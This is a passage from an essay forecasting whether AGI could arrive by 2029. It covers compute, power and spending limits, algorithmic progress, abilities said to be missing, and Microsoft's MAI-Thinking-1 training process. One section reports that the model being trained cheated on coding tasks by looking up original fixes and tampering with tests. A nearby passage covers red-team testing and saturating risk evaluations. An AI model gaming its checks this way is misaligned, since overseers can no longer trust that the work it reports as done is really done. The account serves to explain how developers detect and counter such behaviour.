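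Checking electricity leads to a similar conclusion. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2028 would need 30,000 of Nesov's racks, which draw 600 kilowatts each, or 18 gigawatts in total. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027, so the run would take more power than its entire expected fleet of the year before. The smaller run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 7 gigawatts on the same racks, which OpenAI expects to exceed in 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older study, examined power, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

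### Sites and local opposition

The data centres that would use those gigawatts need land, grid connections and permits, and nearby residents often object to them because of electricity bills, water use or noise. If one town refuses a project, developers can move it to another, and they can split a training run across several sites, so local opposition is more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

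Delay still matters when the deadline is the end of 2029. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, a one-year delay would cut the late-2029 training run from 7.5 × 10²⁸ to 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The likelihood of such a delay is hard to estimate because it depends on many separate local decisions. Developers could partly make up for it by moving chips from serving customers to training.

### Money

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That quarter's bill was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The bill included $5 billion of short-term commitments at much higher prices than Anthropic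 pays under multi-year contracts, which suggests that compute was scarce.

Revenue has kept up so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper offers two explanations. Coding agents may have become useful enough to cause a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023 before OpenAI's growth slowed. Or each new level of ability may open another market, in which case revenue could keep multiplying. Growth may have slowed by December, at least at OpenAI. A Radar Digital headline described OpenAI's revenue as stagnant and reported a forecast that the company would burn through $45 billion in cash.

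A developer that does the $50 billion run of late 2029 would have a yearly compute bill of $1 trillion if final runs remain a tenth of research compute and research remains half of all compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning about $2.8 trillion a year by August 2029 if their revenue tripled every year, and $840 billion if it doubled. With doubling, neither could afford the bill. But if the developer raised the final run's share of research compute to a third, the bill would fall to $300 billion, which either company could cover from its half of the $840 billion. Whether a developer can afford the run therefore depends as much on how many experiments must accompany it as on the price of the run itself.

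Epoch AI expects yearly investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have taken most of the world's chips, they could quadruple their compute each year only if this investment more than doubled annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

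Nesov expects growth in training compute to slow at some point between 2027 and 2029, so that a 4.3-fold increase takes three or four years instead of one. If the slowdown begins after late 2028, the largest training run a year later would use about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the table's slower projection.

Developers might also choose to hold back. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing the limits on loss. Without such limits, a training run 20 to 80 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's looks possible before the end of 2029. Reaching the top of that range requires nearly everything to go right for the developer, including its revenue.

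### How much compute AGI needs

The best-known attempt to answer this is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train.

The lowest estimate was based on a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and become skilled, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was based on evolution. All the nervous systems on Earth might have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for around a billion years, or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, using scaling laws to work out how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity would need. Combined with forecasts of spending, chip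 prices and better methods, the estimates implied a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved that date to 2040.

GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as the lifetime estimate and was not AGI, so matching the brain's arithmetic isn't enough. This doesn't refute the comparison, because evolution had already shaped the brain before the lifetime began, and a network that starts from random numbers has no such head start. The evolutionary estimate is even less useful as a target, since engineers can skip most of what evolution tried.

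Even so, the range shows how much the answer depends on the starting assumption. Suppose we knew only that AGI needs somewhere between GPT-6 Astra's compute and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and considered every factor of ten equally likely. That range spans 14 factors of ten, and growth to 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP covers 1.9 of them, so the chance of passing the threshold by late 2029 would be 14%. If better methods also make each FLOP three times as effective every year, the chance rises to 24%. It would be higher for someone who puts more weight on the low end because current systems can do so much, and lower for someone who thinks AGI needs an ability no existing method can train, such as lasting memory, since more compute won't help in that case.

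Recent models make it even harder to name a single figure. Anthropic set records with training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the compute behind a given ability varies widely between developers. It also depends on the kind of training. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's in-house capability index. OpenAI's o3, which had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5, scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137, even though GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. The companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test settings, but neither difference explains why the later Sonnets improved while their loss barely changed.

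If AGI turns out to need relatively little compute, many developers will be able to attempt it. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If AGI needs 10²⁸ FLOP, only a handful of companies could attempt it, and at 10³⁰ it would be out of reach before 2030 unless methods improved a great deal.

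### Does reinforcement learning become unaffordable?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that scaling up reinforcement learning, one of the main sources of recent progress, was about to become too expensive. He started from charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models. A model's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the compute used to train it by reinforcement learning or to work out its answers, but the rise was only about half as steep for training. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute for answering, or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning.

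At first, such increases add little to the total compute used for training. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.01. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 10,000 brings it to 100 units, which only doubles the total. Multiplying it by 10,000 again brings it to a million units and makes the total about 5,000 times larger. Ord estimated that by late 2025 developers had already made the increases that add little to the total. Further gains would then require much more training compute, or more thinking each time someone used the model.

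The arithmetic is sound. Reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so its share can't grow much more. If total budgets grow 4.3-fold a year until late 2029, compute for reinforcement learning will grow about 80-fold. On Ord's curve, that is a little under half of the way from 20% to 80%.

The reply is that the curve can shift as methods and models improve. The charts describe early models and a single mathematics test, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more from each attempt, and a stronger base model wastes fewer attempts. METR's time horizons have kept growing fast since Ord wrote, which supports this reply. Anthropic set records in 2026 with models whose whole training, including reinforcement learning, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so at least one leading developer has kept improving its models without the enormous amounts of compute that Ord's curve seemed to require.

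Ord's argument still implies a limit to what compute can do alone. If methods did not improve, the 20- to 80-fold growth in compute that developers might afford by late 2029 would lead to a useful improvement in reinforcement learning, but a much smaller one than came from the increase that produced the first reasoning models.

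## Checking whether known methods are enough

Better methods can make up for scarce compute. A developer that finds a better network design, cleaner data or a more efficient way of training gets a stronger model from the same chips. How much this helps before the end of 2029 depends on how fast methods are improving and whether AGI needs an ability that improving current methods won't provide.

### Measuring progress in methods

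Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a yearly compute multiplier, the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The word "algorithmic" is loose, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

Clean comparisons between models are rare, since developers change compute, data and design all at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the effects by placing 179 models on a common capability scale and assuming that

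capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models at several sizes with the same recipe, so comparing models within a generation gives k, which averages 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of improvement in methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

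The result is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, covering 2012 to 2023, found a little under threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Those figures largely leave out post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include it and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author admits that the best guess is somewhat arbitrary and might change from one day to the next.

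### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that some methods help more as models grow. The clearest case is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which began replacing an older design called the LSTM in 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at small sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that methods had improved 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The Transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size against data explained 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

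Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) why this makes the usual measure misleading. Suppose the field had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold as models got bigger, the usual measure would show methods improving by almost 40% a year, even though nobody had improved them. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the Transformer, have probably raised its efficiency less than tenfold.

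If that is right, a slowdown in compute growth in 2028 would also slow progress in methods. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and they covered methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Anthropic's models that set records with less than 10²⁶ FLOP also suggest that capabilities can improve without much more compute.

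For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and newest data together cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two, so the gains overlapped. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They also point out that most of these collections were selected from the same web crawl, and that a fixed stock of text can't be filtered indefinitely.

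The highest estimates instead measure how quickly followers catch up with the leader. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* tracks the least compute that any developer needed to match a given score between 2023 and 2025. That requirement fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, although results for single score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. The first developer of AGI will have neither advantage, so catch-up rates are too high to use for progress at the frontier. Three- to sixfold a year is a reasonable working range there, though the true figure could easily fall outside it.

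### The 13-fold fall in prices

The falling price of AI performance is easy to confuse with algorithmic progress. In September 2026 Epoch AI published David Roodman and Luke Emberson's finding that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

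The 13-fold annual fall is in the price customers pay to run a model, which can fall for reasons that bring AGI no closer. Genewein and colleagues list price competition and more efficient serving as causes, alongside better hardware and algorithms. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, which leaves a factor of almost nine for everything else. Multiplying the 13 by the growth in training compute would count the better chips twice and treat discounts as technical progress.

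Falling prices can still affect when artificial general intelligence arrives. If a project now takes a system $1 million of computing time and prices fall 13-fold each year, the same project will cost about $6,000 in two years. Lower prices do not help with a project that no system can do at any price.

### Combining methods with hardware

Genewein and colleagues calculate the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The result is 11.25-fold growth a year. The first two factors determine how large a training run can be. In the previous section's projections, that size grows 27-fold or 80-fold by late 2029. The table multiplies each of these figures by the gain from three years of better methods.

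| Yearly gain from methods | Effective compute if the largest run grows 27-fold | Effective compute if it grows 80-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 times today's | 80 times |
| 2.1-fold | 250 times | 740 times |
| 3-fold | 730 times | 2,200 times |
| 6-fold | 5,800 times | 17,000 times |
| 10-fold | 27,000 times | 80,000 times |

Uncertainty about methods matters far more here than uncertainty about compute. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the 5,800- to 17,000-fold increase in the sixfold row would raise capability by roughly 1.5 to 1.6 points on their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That would put the best models of late 2029 ahead of today's by about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

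Even that much progress might not produce AGI. A single scale averages over abilities, and critics say a few essential ones are missing altogether.

### Learning continuously after training

People get better at a job by doing it, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflects this.

As substitutes, developers can put information in a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, or have its software save notes for later. Byrnes describes how engineers made long windows practical. The original Transformer needed too much memory to handle long texts efficiently. A 2019 redesign needed less memory but performed worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost performance. Another technique, YaRN, lets developers train a model mostly on short texts and then adapt it to long ones. If a worker reads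 and hears 2,000 words an hour, a window of a million tokens holds about nine working weeks of that input. An agent fills the window faster because its own reasoning takes up space too.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning shows how much a substitute can achieve, but those tasks are short. Notes work well for facts and decisions, and much worse for skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. A developer could retrain the model every month on its recent work, but would then need a way to stop it from losing old skills or learning to repeat its mistakes. Of the abilities said to be missing, this one looks the easiest to work around, since AGI as defined here can include tools and memory. No public test yet shows an AI getting better at a job over several months of doing it.

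### Learning from few examples

Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, encounters about 200 million words by age 18. Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier pretraining, at least 500,000 times as much.

Some people reply that human senses take in far more than words. The essayist Gwern Branwen finds this unconvincing in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), because most sensory input is repetitive, and people who are blind or deaf receive much less of it but often have normal fluid intelligence. Others point out that people replay their memories. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* answered that someone replaying yesterday's events is probably not paying attention to today's, so the replay takes the place of new data.

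Yet neural networks do surprisingly well in narrow comparisons. Branwen cites models that learned to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book, and an experiment that compared a Transformer's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on about as much language as a child hears and reached roughly the level of GPT-2. This shows that models can be trained with less data, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, so the result doesn't establish that the same is true of frontier models.

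A trained model may not need to match a child at learning, because pretraining has already given it a broad education. Specialised work for which few records exist is a harder problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that with today's algorithms, automating the whole economy would take a huge amount of data, perhaps millions of worked examples for every job. It predicts that AI researchers will invent an algorithm that needs far fewer examples. That may happen, but the paper still concedes that current methods would be a very slow way to cover all cognitive work.

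### Having original ideas

In 2025 this was the easiest weakness to demonstrate. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who nonetheless expected very powerful AI soon, gave two examples in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A language model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, flawlessly but make basic mistakes when a question departed from the textbook. When Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was meant to prove, and newer versions only made this error harder to spot.

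Those examples are now out of date. AI still has gaps, but it can go well beyond its textbooks. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, written so that the proof checker Lean can verify every step. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

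Benson-Tilsen's version of the objection still partly holds, because it concerns where concepts come from. In this view, a child works out for itself what a chair is and later attaches the word, while a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. Demski cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a name to something it already had.

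Proofs of famous conjectures don't settle this, because somebody else chose the question and a proof is easy to recognise once it exists. Much research consists of deciding what to ask. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and Epoch AI's test of whether AI can automate AI research gave the answer "not yet", as Stewart reports. The evidence is consistent with AI being excellent at solving problems but still poor at choosing them. That remains a serious handicap for research, though for most professional work it is a much smaller one than critics had in mind in 2025.

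### Staying reliable over long work

Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and OpenAI's agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. But AI has completed some very long projects. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

These successes all depended on a good way to catch errors. The agent in the earlier example, which is 80% reliable at each of ten steps, finishes correctly only 11% of the time without checks. If a checker catches half of the agent's mistakes, and the agent retries the step each time it catches one, the figure rises to 31%. With a checker that catches 90%, it rises to 78%. Proof checkers and software tests can be that good, which helps explain why mathematics and programming are so far ahead.

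By the same arithmetic, even the 90% checker leaves only an 8% chance of a correct result over a hundred steps. And no program can check whether a legal strategy or a hiring decision was a mistake. Reliability will probably keep improving without a new kind of AI, but in such fields it depends on models learning to judge their own work, which is harder to train.

### Three views of what is missing

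Some people think that existing methods will be enough if developers keep improving and enlarging them. Amodei's forecast for the next few years assumes that the trend continues. Branwen writes that deep learning has begun to look like "the final AI paradigm", despite listing several puzzles that it leaves unexplained. The best evidence for this view is that larger models and better training overcame many earlier objections within a year or two.

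Others expect that AGI needs one or two more advances, which researchers can find. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Demski shares this view and points to two recent advances of about the right size. Training on human preferences turned a text predictor into ChatGPT in 2022, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems produced reasoning models in 2024. The two views are hard to separate because reasoning models count as an existing method today, but a 2023 list of missing pieces could fairly have included them.

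A third group thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text does not give a machine a usable model of the physical world. He wants systems that learn from video, predict what will happen in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, and plan with those predictions. So far there is little evidence for this view. Branwen notes that training on robot data had not improved models at other tasks, while robots had gained a lot from language models. AGI as defined here also excludes physical labour, where LeCun's criticism applies most strongly.

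Byrnes bases the case on the brain instead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, and that the design must be fairly simple because it fits in the genome. People with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets. No one knows how the algorithm works, so at least one very powerful method remains undiscovered. Byrnes also believes that language models will never be able to found and run a large company without human help, but he declines to argue for this in the essay. The argument from the brain supports only the claim that another method exists, not that current methods are insufficient.

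### Could a new kind of system arrive suddenly?

Byrnes expects that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He also expects that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level version. He doesn't take his view of language models to mean that AGI is far off.

The claim about hardware is extreme. Such a card performs around 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. The human-lifetime estimate in Cotra's report was 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the card about 300 years. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and the largest developers have many times that computing power. If the missing idea exists and is as efficient as a brain, developers will be able to use it on hardware they already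 have.

The weaker part is the expectation that the idea will work so well so soon. Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology rarely appears suddenly when someone could have invented it years earlier, and cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin among the exceptions. The Transformer is a more relevant precedent, and it is evidence against that expectation. Its advantage was modest in small models and became enormous only as developers scaled it up over several years. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the next such advance may also look unremarkable in small experiments.

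Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a large reward, even if its solution turns out to be simple. The proof of November 2026 supports the idea that such problems can be solved with little warning. But it is also some evidence against his prediction that language models will be no more important to the discovery of the new system than other research tools have been.

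AGI could arrive suddenly and still be many years away. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away, which puts most of the probability after 2029. If the chance of discovery is instead the same every year, with a 50% chance of it happening within 15 years, the chance over the next three years is 13%. The possibility of such a discovery therefore adds something to the odds of AGI before 2030, even for people who don't expect language models to get there, but it can't justify a confident forecast.

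### Can anyone be confident that AGI is close?

The 2025 debate was about how confident to be that AGI will arrive soon. Demski gave about a 50% chance that an AI capable of rapidly improving itself without limit would exist by 2029, which is a more demanding milestone than AGI. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030.

Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary school child, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from what humans write. Demski accepted this and offered a better argument. Imitation limits a model to what people can produce. Training on human preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and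 training on checkable problems raises it again, because the model can discover solutions that no one has shown it.

An onlooker objected that Demski had a fix for each weakness anyone named, but that there would always be another weakness. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again.

Benson-Tilsen kept asking what justified the step from "AI does many new things" to "AI will soon do everything". General intelligence probably requires several deep ideas, and nothing shows that the field already has most of them. The training data can't supply them, since mathematicians publish their proofs and leave out the false starts. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, the task may have required less of it than people thought.

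Demski had guessed that the bad proofs reflected how companies trained their models rather than a basic limit, and the proofs of 2026 support this. They also weaken the argument about false starts, because a model produces many of its own during reinforcement learning. Benson-Tilsen can still reply that famous theorems required less general intelligence than everyone assumed. That may be true, but if the same reply can be made after every success, it isn't evidence of anything. It would be more convincing if sceptics named in advance a task they would accept as evidence of general intelligence.

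Benson-Tilsen has the stronger case on how confident a forecast can be. Demski remarked that his own forecast had moved between single-digit years and decades depending on whom he had talked to last, which suggests that the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement. Much depends on how many advances are still needed and how often they arrive. If major advances keep arriving at random at the recent rate of two in four years, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 78%, of at least two 44%, and of at least three 19%. These figures are generous, because they assume that AGI needs every advance and that developers can use each one at once. If the missing ideas are the rarer kind Benson-Tilsen has in mind, and appear once every ten years on average, the chance of finding even one by the end of 2029 is 26%.

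## Checking whether a developer is ready to train and use such a system

Even if the chips and the ideas exist, an organisation still has to turn them into a working system. Before a full training run starts, it needs:

1. staff who have trained models at a similar scale;
2. software that keeps a large cluster of chips working;
3. a reliable way to choose among competing ideas;
4. data for pretraining and practice tasks for post-training;
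5. tests that can stop a release.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked on all five for years but publish few details. Microsoft is newer to frontier training and has published many details. It had relied on OpenAI's models and began trying to become self-sufficient around late 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026 it announced a reasoning model that it had trained from scratch, without using other developers' models as teachers. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report, describes how it built the process.

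### Keeping a large cluster working

Microsoft pretrained the model on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and hardware fails often at that scale. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, cites 419 failures in the 54 days that Meta spent training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. That is about one every three hours, and software recovered from 99% of them automatically. At the same rate per chip, a run on a million chips would have a failure about every three minutes. Foreman's team needs about a minute to reload a saved copy of a model with 20 billion parameters. Restarting the whole cluster after every failure would waste much of the run, so the software has to replace a faulty part while the other chips keep working.

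Some failures trigger no error message. One of Foreman's jobs stopped producing output on a Friday night. After 30 minutes, a monitoring program shut the job down, replaced one computer and restarted the job with nobody watching.

Microsoft kept spare machines ready and let a machine join the cluster only after it had passed a series of stress tests. Its pretraining run lost 51 hours to problems, about 10% of the total time. Chips that kept running but worked too slowly accounted for the largest share, 18 hours.

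Microsoft's chips also achieved only about 20% of their peak speed, half the utilisation assumed in this report's earlier chip counts. The model uses a small part of its network for each token, which saves arithmetic but makes the chips exchange more data. A developer that reached 20% on a much larger run would need twice as many chips as in those counts, or twice as much time.

Experience with smaller models only partly transfers to larger ones. Foreman's team had finished two runs with 2-billion-parameter models before it tried one with 80 billion. The larger run failed within 14 steps with each of three methods for adjusting the parameters, and Foreman blames a problem with numerical precision at that size rather than badly chosen settings. Microsoft's engineers gained their experience over five generations of the model, and redesigns usually made training less efficient at first. The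 fourth generation cut utilisation from 22% to 16%, and many rounds of software improvements raised it only to 20%.

### Choosing among competing ideas

To test an idea, Microsoft trains models of several sizes with and without it and calculates the compute multiplier at each size. It looks for ideas that keep their advantage as models grow. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, writes in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that small teams do this work, pursuing falsifiable goals over short periods.

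Between the second and fifth generations, these methods gave a multiplier of 1.69. Utilisation fell from 22% to 20% over the same period, so the saving in chip time was about 1.5-fold.

Small tests can still lead a developer to choose the wrong idea. Microsoft compared two mixtures of training data, one with more science and one with more code. The science-heavy mixture did better on science in small models. Microsoft then trained a larger model on each mixture, with 23 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and about 20 trillion tokens. Midway through training, the code-heavy mixture began to do better, even on science.

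Each of those two runs took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The final pretraining run, with 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10²⁴. Microsoft used almost 90% as much compute on this one comparison as on the final run. A developer planning a $15 billion run in 2028 would need about $13 billion for an equivalent test. It will have to use pilot runs that are smaller relative to the full run, so it will depend more on predicting the full run correctly.

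### Building practice tasks

To create programming tasks for reinforcement learning, Microsoft started with 102 million proposed changes to public software projects. It kept the 4.87 million that included tests and were linked to a description of a problem. An AI agent then tried to rebuild the software around each one. After checking that the tests failed before the change and passed after it, Microsoft had 265,617 usable tasks, about one for every 380 original changes.

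The model being trained cheated on these tasks by looking up the original fix online or in the project's history, or by tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, removed the later history and restored the test files before scoring.

This worked because programmers publish their work together with tests. Most professions have nothing comparable. For general helpfulness, Microsoft trained a second model to predict human ratings. In one audit, that model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 88% of the responses that broke Microsoft's safety policy, so Microsoft added a separate safety check that overrides the rating. Anyone training an AI for law or management would face similar scoring problems, and mistakes would be harder to spot.

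AI can reduce the work of creating practice tasks. Microsoft used language models to create more than 150 simulated workplaces, with 130,000 tasks such as booking travel and managing stock, from plain-English descriptions. If that approach extends to most office work, a shortage of practice tasks need not delay AGI by much. But the usefulness of a simulated task depends on accurate scoring, which Microsoft AI found the hardest part to get right outside mathematics and code.

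### What Microsoft achieved

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 52.8%, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. It did much worse than Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, scoring 46.0% to Opus's 65.4%. Human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. Microsoft trained the model with about a third of GPT-4's estimated training compute, not counting reinforcement learning.

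In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a larger base model that it had pretrained in 38 days on 16,000 GB200s (Le Monde Informatique, *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*). Suleyman told staff that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a quarter of the compute (凤凰网, *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, 2026, relaying Business Insider). Outsiders can't check that comparison because it relied on confidential information about OpenAI's models. A month later Suleyman published a score on OpenAI's own test of prediction error and described the two models more modestly, as "in the same ballpark" (Faisal, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, 2026).

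So a newer developer can build most of the process in about two years. Microsoft has unusual advantages for a newcomer, though, because it owns data centres and gets early access to OpenAI's best models and intellectual property. It also hasn't done a training run close to the size that AGI might need. If utilisation stayed at 20%, MAI-Base-2 took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs projected for late 2028 are 330 to 650 times bigger.

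### Tests that can stop a release

Microsoft's own testers tried to make the model break its rules in more than 2,170 scenarios over 15 rounds during development. Fixing what they found cut the success rate of attacks in the most important categories by about 22%. Microsoft did not run structured tests for dangerous capabilities, and its own testers did not attack the model while it was using tools. This much testing may be acceptable for a mid-sized model in 2026 but would be far too little for an AGI.

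Anthropic tests much more but is still running out of useful tests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The models now do so well on these tests that the results can no longer show they lack a worrying ability. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

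Good replacements take a long time to make, as METR's struggle to build longer tasks shows. A developer that wants to test an AGI in late 2028 should be designing the tests well before then. The leading companies are further from meeting this requirement than any of the other four.

### Working back from 31 December 2028

Several forecasters expect AGI or something close to it by the end of 2028. The table gives the latest date each stage can begin for that to happen, assuming that pilot runs take three to six months, pretraining three to four, post-training two to four, and testing and government access one to two.

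| Stage | If every stage is short | If every stage is long |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs, with the recipe fixed | Late March 2028 | Late August 2027 |
| Pretraining | Late June 2028 | Late February 2028 |
| Post-training | Late September 2028 | Late June 2028 |
| Testing and government access | Late November 2028 | Late October 2028 |

This leaves the developer 9 to 16 months from December 2026 to settle the recipe. Small changes are still possible during the pilot runs, but a new network design discovered in the summer of 2028 will come too late for this run. The chips must also be working by the time pretraining starts, so the developer has to order them and start on the buildings long before then.

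The deadline lowers the earlier estimate of how many advances might arrive in time. At the recent rate of two major advances in four years, the chance of at least one before the recipe is fixed is between 31% and 48%. If the target is instead AGI by the end of 2029, every date in the table moves a year later and the chance rises to between 58% and 69%. The earlier figure for that target was 78% because it counted advances up to the end of 2029.

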